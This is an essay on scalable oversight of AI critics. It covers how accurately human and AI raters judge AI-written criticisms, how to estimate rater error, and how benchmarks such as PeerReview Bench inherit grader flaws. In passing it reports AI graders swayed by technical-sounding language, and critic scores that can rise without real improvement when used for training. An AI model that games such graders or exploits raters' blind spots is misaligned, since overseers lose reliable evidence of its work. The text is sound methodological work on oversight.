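Researchers can use inserted flaws and known false criticisms to measure how accurate raters are, but only on questions whose answers the researchers already know. AI critics are most useful where nobody knows the answer. If a critic reports an error in a proof, and none of the raters could have found that error unaided, the raters' verdict may be the only evidence available, and the researcher has to decide how much to trust it.

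### Checking and finding

The case for trusting the raters is that checking a stated flaw is often much easier than finding it. Suppose a program lists 8,633 as a prime number. A reviewer could read the code for an hour without noticing the error, but if a critic points out that 8,633 = 89 × 97, the reviewer can confirm it in a minute by multiplying. McAleese and colleagues note that training on human feedback relies on a similar gap, because people can usually evaluate an AI's output faster than they could produce a good one themselves. They also predicted that even experienced experts would soon be unable to assess models' work reliably.

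The main reply is that this only helps if the claim breaks into steps the rater can check. Suppose the critic says instead that the program wrongly leaves out 8,641, which is prime. No single multiplication can confirm this, so the rater has to try dividing 8,641 by all 24 primes below 93 or trust a computer to do it. Errors also accumulate over a long chain of steps. A rater who checks each step correctly 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of checking all ten steps of an argument correctly.

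Other claims can hardly be broken into steps. In the study of *Nature*-family papers by Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer objected that one paper was attempting something "mathematically impossible" by using data that gave only relative amounts to estimate how the absolute amounts of different things vary together. A rater could confirm from a textbook that this mathematical problem is real. But both scientists who judged the criticism rejected it, because the paper's method had been designed to deal with that problem. To judge the criticism correctly, a rater had to understand why the general result didn't apply.

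Making a critique's claims easy to check doesn't help a rater notice what it omits unless the rater has a list to compare it with. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models that grade AI-written medical notes. The models were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. They improved somewhat when they checked each fact in the transcript of the visit against the note. The transcript served as the list, but a rater judging a critique of a new proof has no list of the proof's flaws.

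Laying out the steps does not guarantee better judgments either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had people look for errors in the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Their new display spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

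### Critiques of critiques

If judging a critique is easier than writing one, judging a critique of a critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. (They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied persuasive answers.) They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most experienced full-time annotators, and gave them 64 multiple-choice questions in each of several subjects.

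In the first stage, people answered a question and explained their reasoning. In the second, other people read two of these answers, wrote a critique, and gave their own answer to the question. In the third, people read two critiques along with the original answers, and again answered the question. Some subjects had a fourth stage, which added two critiques of critiques. The researchers then repeated the experiment with answers and critiques from an AI model, Qwen2.5-72B. They used harder mathematics questions for this, taking the last two multiple-choice questions from each school examination instead of the first ten.

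| What people read before answering | Accuracy with human material | Accuracy with AI material | The AI's own accuracy in that material |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 66.3% | 43.8% | |
| Two answers | 82.5% | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Two critiques as well | 90.6% | 70.3% | 61.7% |
| Two critiques of critiques as well | 93.8% | 65.6% | 64.1% |

In the human-only trial, accuracy rose at every stage, partly because more people worked on each question. By the third stage, two people had answered, two had written critiques, and a fifth was judging them. Wen and colleagues controlled for this with a majority vote among five people who answered independently, which was right 81.8% of the time. The critiques gained about 9 points over this vote, compared with the full rise of 24 points. In the other four subjects, the gain was between 1.6 and 5.1 points, where a single question is worth 1.6 points.

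Most of the rise from 43.8% to 68.8% with AI material could have come from copying the model's answers. Someone who chose at random between its two answers would have scored 63.3%, so people's own judgment added at most 5.5 points, or about three and a half questions out of 64. The margins at the next two stages were 8.6 and 1.6 points. An accuracy of around 70% on 64 questions has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so none of these margins is convincing by itself.

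Wen and colleagues ran the same comparison with a smaller model and with an English test. Across both subjects and both models, people beat the AI's previous stage in 10 of 12 comparisons, by about 4 points on average. The comparisons share people and questions, so they aren't 12 independent tests, but people probably did add something. Their accuracy also depended heavily on the model. They were right only 53.1% of the time when they read the smaller model's answers to the same mathematics questions.

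The choice of questions favours the method, because the researchers removed every question that the model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. On the questions it always got wrong, people would have seen two wrong answers and then critiques that reached wrong conclusions. These cases are the closest to a flaw that the rater couldn't have found. A separate experiment with AI judges suggests how poorly a judge can do on them. Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers it saw was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. People may be harder to mislead, but we can't tell from their average scores.

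The experiment also differed from critique rating in that it recorded whether people reached the right answer to the original question, not whether they correctly accepted or rejected each claim in a critique. Someone could read two confused critiques, ignore them and solve the problem. The right answer was also always among the options, whereas a rater who judges a critique of a program has no list of possible bugs to choose from. A current model would doubtless lift people's scores well above 70%, but the scores could rise just because the model was right more often, so they wouldn't show that people can tell when it is wrong.

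*Confirmation bias* (2025) also tested a way to help people judge a stronger model. In the second of its two studies, people could search the internet freely to check a model's output, and some also received AI-written guidance on how to research the question. The guidance gave no advantage over reading the model's output alone. This result isn't decisive, because experts judged many of the guidelines unhelpful.

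### Criticisms that no human reviewer had raised

Real critiques of difficult work provide another test. Kim and colleagues compared each AI criticism with everything the human reviewers had written about the same paper, and estimated that 26.0% of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart. The scientists judged 81.8% of these AI-only criticisms correct, compared with 84.4% of those a human had also raised, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the AI-only criticisms are mostly valid observations that the human reviewers missed.

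Human reviewers might have been able to find a flaw even if none of them raised it. They seldom repeat one another's criticisms either. Only 25.8% of one reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another human's review of the same paper. The scientists also rated a smaller share of the AI-only criticisms as highly significant (57.6% against 63.5%), so human reviewers may have noticed some of them but thought them too minor to include.

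Some doubt also remains about which criticisms were AI-only. The researchers had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, so they used GPT-5.4, which wrongly matched 3.2% of the non-matching pairs in a test set. A typical paper had about 25 human criticisms, so if errors were independent, an AI criticism with no real counterpart would have a 56% chance of at least one false match. The researchers corrected their totals for the model's errors, which is why the 26.0% has a wide confidence interval (15.9% to 34.5%). But correcting the totals doesn't show which criticisms the model misclassified. Anyone studying the AI-only criticisms closely should have a person confirm that they belong in the group.

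The correction they used, named after the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, can also be applied to the scientists. If raters accept a share A of all criticisms, including a share a of the true ones and a share b of the false ones, then the real share of true criticisms is

(A − b) / (a − b).

This is the earlier formula for false criticisms, rewritten in terms of acceptances. Nobody has measured a and b for these scientists, so the error rates in the table below are hypothetical. A is 81.8% throughout.

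| True criticisms accepted | False criticisms accepted | Real share of true criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 82% |
| 95% | 40% | 76% |
| 95% | 60% | 62% |
| 85% | 20% | 95% |

The third row describes raters who can't test most of the claims and accept those that sound right. The last row describes strict raters, who reject many true criticisms along with most false ones. Kim and colleagues told their scientists to reject anything doubtful, so the real figure could be higher than 81.8%.

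Rater errors also magnify the uncertainty due to chance. The 81.8% figure has a confidence interval of 75.3% to 87.9%. With the error rates in the third row, that range becomes 44% to 80%.

The similar acceptance rates for AI-only and shared criticisms are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the scientists accepted 40% of the false criticisms that a human had also raised, but 60% of the false AI-only ones, which concerned less familiar matters. Then 81% of the shared criticisms would be true and 62% of the AI-only ones, even though their acceptance rates differed by less than three points. There could also be an error in the opposite direction, because the scientists rated every review of a paper and may have accepted an AI's criticism more readily when they saw that a human had made the same point.

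### Estimating rater error from the ratings alone

Statistical methods called latent-class models could estimate a and b without knowing which criticisms are true. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) describes their use in medicine, where a disease may have several imperfect tests but no perfect one. The model assumes that every patient belongs to one of two hidden classes, diseased or healthy, and uses the pattern of test results to estimate how common the disease is and how often each test errs. For critiques, the hidden classes are true and false criticisms, and the raters are the tests.

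Suppose three raters judge every criticism. They have the same error rates, and they err independently once we know whether a criticism is true. If θ is the share of true criticisms, then

- any one rater accepts a share θa + (1 − θ)b of the criticisms;
- any two raters both accept a share θa² + (1 − θ)b²;
- all three accept a share θa³ + (1 − θ)b³.

The researcher can observe all three shares, but has to assume that raters accept true criticisms more often than false ones, because the equations alone don't determine which class is which. Under that assumption, if the shares are 84%, 75.4% and 69.9%, the only solution is that 80% of the criticisms are true, and that raters accept 95% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones.

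This assumption is weaker than the one behind a majority vote. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that a vote recovers the truth only if raters are right more often than not about both classes. Raters who each accept 60% of false criticisms don't meet this condition. If nine such raters err independently, their majority vote accepts 73% of false criticisms.

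With only two ratings per criticism, there are too few equations to work out the raters' error rates. A researcher can get more equations by comparing two groups of criticisms, but must then assume that the error rates are the same in both. A rough attempt with AI-written and human-written criticisms, using the counts derived earlier from Kim and colleagues' figures, gives an impossible catch rate of 129%. This could be chance, because there were so few joint rejections, but more likely one of the assumptions is wrong. For example, the scientists may have found false AI criticisms easier to recognise than false human ones.

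A researcher can tell that an impossible estimate is wrong, but shared blind spots can also produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible. Suppose that out of 100 criticisms, 70 are true, 15 are crude inventions and 15 are subtle inventions. Raters accept 10% of the crude inventions. They can't distinguish the subtle ones from true criticisms, so they accept 95% of both. The latent-class model will then separate the criticisms into 85 that raters usually accept and 15 that they usually reject. A researcher would conclude that 85% of the criticisms are true and that raters catch 90% of the false ones, when in fact 70% are true and raters catch about half of the false ones. The model fits the ratings exactly, so no test of fit can expose the mistake, and adding raters with the same blind spot would only make the estimate look more precise.

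Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove the general result. If raters' errors can depend on one another in any way, the ratings alone are compatible with every value of θ from 0% to 100%. This is because the ratings could have the same pattern for true and false criticisms, in which case they would contain no information about which are true. Assuming that true criticisms get at least as many acceptances as false ones doesn't narrow this range, because the numbers could still be equal. Their paper is about AI models that label text, but the same mathematics applies to human raters.

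Some models allow for correlated errors, but their users have to assume what form the correlation takes. Cerullo and colleagues simulated tests with various patterns of dependence and found that the model with independent errors did badly for most of them. One popular alternative, which allows only a restricted set of correlations, sometimes did even worse, and a more flexible one did best overall. They also say the independence assumption is rarely if ever valid in clinical practice, and it seems no safer for raters who have similar training and read the same persuasive text.

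Information from outside the ratings can rescue the estimate. If the researcher knows that raters accept at least a share a of true criticisms and reject at least a share d of false ones, Chen and colleagues show that

(A + d − 1) / d ≤ θ ≤ A / a,

however the raters' errors depend on one another. For the 81.8% of AI-only criticisms that scientists accepted, suppose we knew that they accept at least 95% of true criticisms and reject at least 60% of false ones. Then between 70% and 86% would be true. If we could be sure only that they reject 40% of false ones, the range would widen to between 55% and 86%. The researcher should also record which rater gave each answer, not just the number of votes. In an example with three AI models that label toxic text, calibrating each model separately roughly halved the width of the range.

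### Other sources of truth

To calibrate raters, the researcher needs some criticisms whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's rating. The main ways to get them settle different questions.

| Source | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Whether the program behaves as the critic claims on a given input | Whether that behaviour matters, and what happens on other inputs |
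| Inserted flaws | Whether a critic or rater notices a flaw that is known to exist | Whether the critic's other claims are true |
| Machine-checked proofs | Whether a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| Correction by the author | Whether someone who knows the work well accepts the flaw | Criticisms that the author disputes or ignores |
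| Later replication | Whether the result holds up | Whether the critic was right about the reason |

A machine-checked proof is the most direct remedy for raters who can't follow an argument. OpenAI released a formal proof along with its AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A rater who has such a proof only needs to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. A critic can use the same tools to prove that a step is false, by giving a counterexample that a computer verifies. But a step that the critic fails to formalise may still be true.

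An author's admission of error is good evidence that a criticism is right, because authors have reasons not to admit error. Withdrawing a paper is stronger evidence than changing a sentence, which the author may do just to satisfy a reviewer. A refusal to admit error is weak evidence that the criticism is wrong, since authors may refuse even when it is right. Replication takes longest, and it tests the result more than the criticism. A result can hold up even if the original experiment was badly designed, or fail for a reason the critic never mentioned.

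Expert solutions are also often used as the source of truth, and they can be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists who had already solved them. They chose problems whose answers couldn't be guessed. They also turned formulas into numbers by supplying a value for every quantity, including irrelevant ones, so that they could grade answers without asking a person or an AI whether two formulas were equivalent.

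GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers at first thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they consulted the specialists who had contributed those problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once these were corrected, Astra's answers proved right in every case. The specialists were the people best placed to find the errors, but they had missed them until the model's answers differed from theirs. A rater who had used the original solutions to judge a critique of them would have rejected true criticisms.

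Agreement between an expert and a model is much better evidence that both are right when the answer is a long decimal number than when it is yes or no, since two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same number. It still isn't conclusive. Both may take the same faulty formula from the literature, and Chandra and colleagues mention that some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems.

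A larger audit found the same weakness in published tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers examine answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. The auditors sorted the cases into model errors, grader errors and faults in the question or its official solution. In one grader error, the automatic grader gave the model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the official answer, √6P/18. On the three benchmarks that drew on public sources, the auditors attributed only 4 of 152 cases to model errors. On another benchmark, written by specialists in condensed matter physics, they had to repair 29 of the 50 questions.

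On four of the benchmarks, the auditors examined only questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong, so they could find right answers marked wrong but not the reverse. Such an audit tends to raise scores even if both kinds of error are equally common. A study of critiques has the same bias if experts review only the criticisms that raters rejected.

Once one of these sources has settled a sample of criticisms, the researcher can measure a and b on that sample and apply them to the rest. But criticisms that can be settled this way are probably easier to judge. Raters who catch 80% of false claims about what a program does may catch far fewer false claims about whether a climate model is realistic. It is best to calibrate each type of claim separately and to give only a range for types that no outside source can settle.

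### An adjudication procedure

Many studies ask a third person to settle disputed ratings and treat the rest as correct. This leaves untouched the errors that both raters made. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also reviewing a random sample of agreements, for exactly this reason. They were writing about clinicians and AI judges of medical text, but the following procedure adapts their advice to critiques:

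1. Before anyone sees the ratings, decide which questions have one right answer. Whether a paper corrects for a certain bias is such a question. Whether the lack of a correction is serious may not be, and then the study should report how opinion divided, without forcing a single label.
2. Have two raters judge each criticism independently, and keep their original answers permanently.
3. Give the adjudicator every disputed criticism, a random sample of those that both raters accepted, and a random sample of those that both rejected. Mix them together, and hide the raters' votes and the identity of the critic.
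4. Have the adjudicator try an outside test first, such as running the code, finding the passage or working through the algebra, and record what the test was. "Unresolved" must be an allowed answer.
5. After recording a verdict, the adjudicator reads the raters' notes and may change it. Keep both versions.
6. Weight the samples to represent all the criticisms they came from.

Hiding the votes matters because even experts can be swayed. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading mammograms.

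The numbers from Kim and colleagues show how much checking a sample of the agreements could change the estimate of false criticisms. Two scientists both accepted 743 criticisms, both rejected 36, and disagreed about 129. Suppose an adjudicator examines all the disputed and jointly rejected criticisms and finds that 60 of the disputed ones and 33 of the rejected ones are false. If we assume that every joint acceptance is correct, the total is 93 false criticisms, or 10%. If the adjudicator also examines 100 of the joint acceptances and finds 10 false ones, that implies about 74 among all 743, and the total rises to 167, or 18%. The sample is small, so the true number among the joint acceptances could be anywhere from about 40 to 130, but it would be a mistake to leave it out. At half an hour each, the extra 100 criticisms would take 50 hours, about a tenth of the time the scientists spent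 on the original ratings.

The adjudicator may have the same blind spots as the raters. To check for this, the researcher can include criticisms already known to be true or false, and report verdicts based on an outside test separately from those based on the adjudicator's opinion. If most verdicts on the criticisms the raters jointly accepted are "unresolved", the study has reached the limit of what its experts can judge.

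### What automatic graders inherit

Errors that survive adjudication can affect later work that relies on the ratings. Kim and colleagues used their scientists' ratings to build PeerReview Bench, which automatically scores new AI reviewers on 78 papers. Its precision score is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that an AI grader judges correct, significant and well supported. Its recall score is the share of the human reviewers' good criticisms that the AI reviewer also raises.

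The recall score doesn't count flaws that no human reviewer found. An AI reviewer that discovers a fatal error but repeats none of the human reviewers' criticisms would have a recall of zero. If the human reviewers all missed the same type of flaw, the benchmark's list of criticisms omits it too. Raising recall makes the AI's reviews more like the human reviewers', which is useful up to a point but doesn't help with flaws that people can't find.

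The precision score depends on a grader that the researchers checked against the scientists' verdicts. As a grader, GPT-5.4 rejected 41 of the 743 criticisms that both scientists had accepted, and accepted 13 of the 36 that both had rejected, so it missed 36% of the clearest false criticisms. Ten of those 13 were AI-written, and Kim and colleagues found that precise technical language had led the grader to accept them. Of the 41 wrongly rejected criticisms, 29 were human-written. The grader often rejected a criticism because the paper answered part of it, and it also penalised informal wording. These count as errors only if the scientists' joint verdicts were right.

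The benchmark's scores can also be compared with the scientists' ratings of the same three AI reviewers. Both columns give the average share of criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported.

| AI reviewer | According to the scientists | According to PeerReview Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The order is the same, but GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3.0 Pro grows from 10 points to 36. The comparison isn't exact, because the two sets of papers differ slightly and the benchmark may have used new reviews, but these factors seem unlikely to explain a difference of 29 points for one reviewer and 3 for another. Kim and colleagues advise caution when the grader and the reviewer are from the same model family. The 88.9% figure should not be read as the share of GPT-5.2's criticisms that a scientist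 would endorse.

The risk grows when developers use such scores to choose or train a critic. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that the scores can then keep rising without the work improving, and recommend testing each new version on cases not used in its development, with assessors who don't know the judge's scores. For a critic, those cases should include flaws that the original raters missed and an outside source has confirmed. The benchmark should also store the reason for each label, so that when a proof, correction or replication later overturns one, its maintainers can fix the label and rescore every affected critic.
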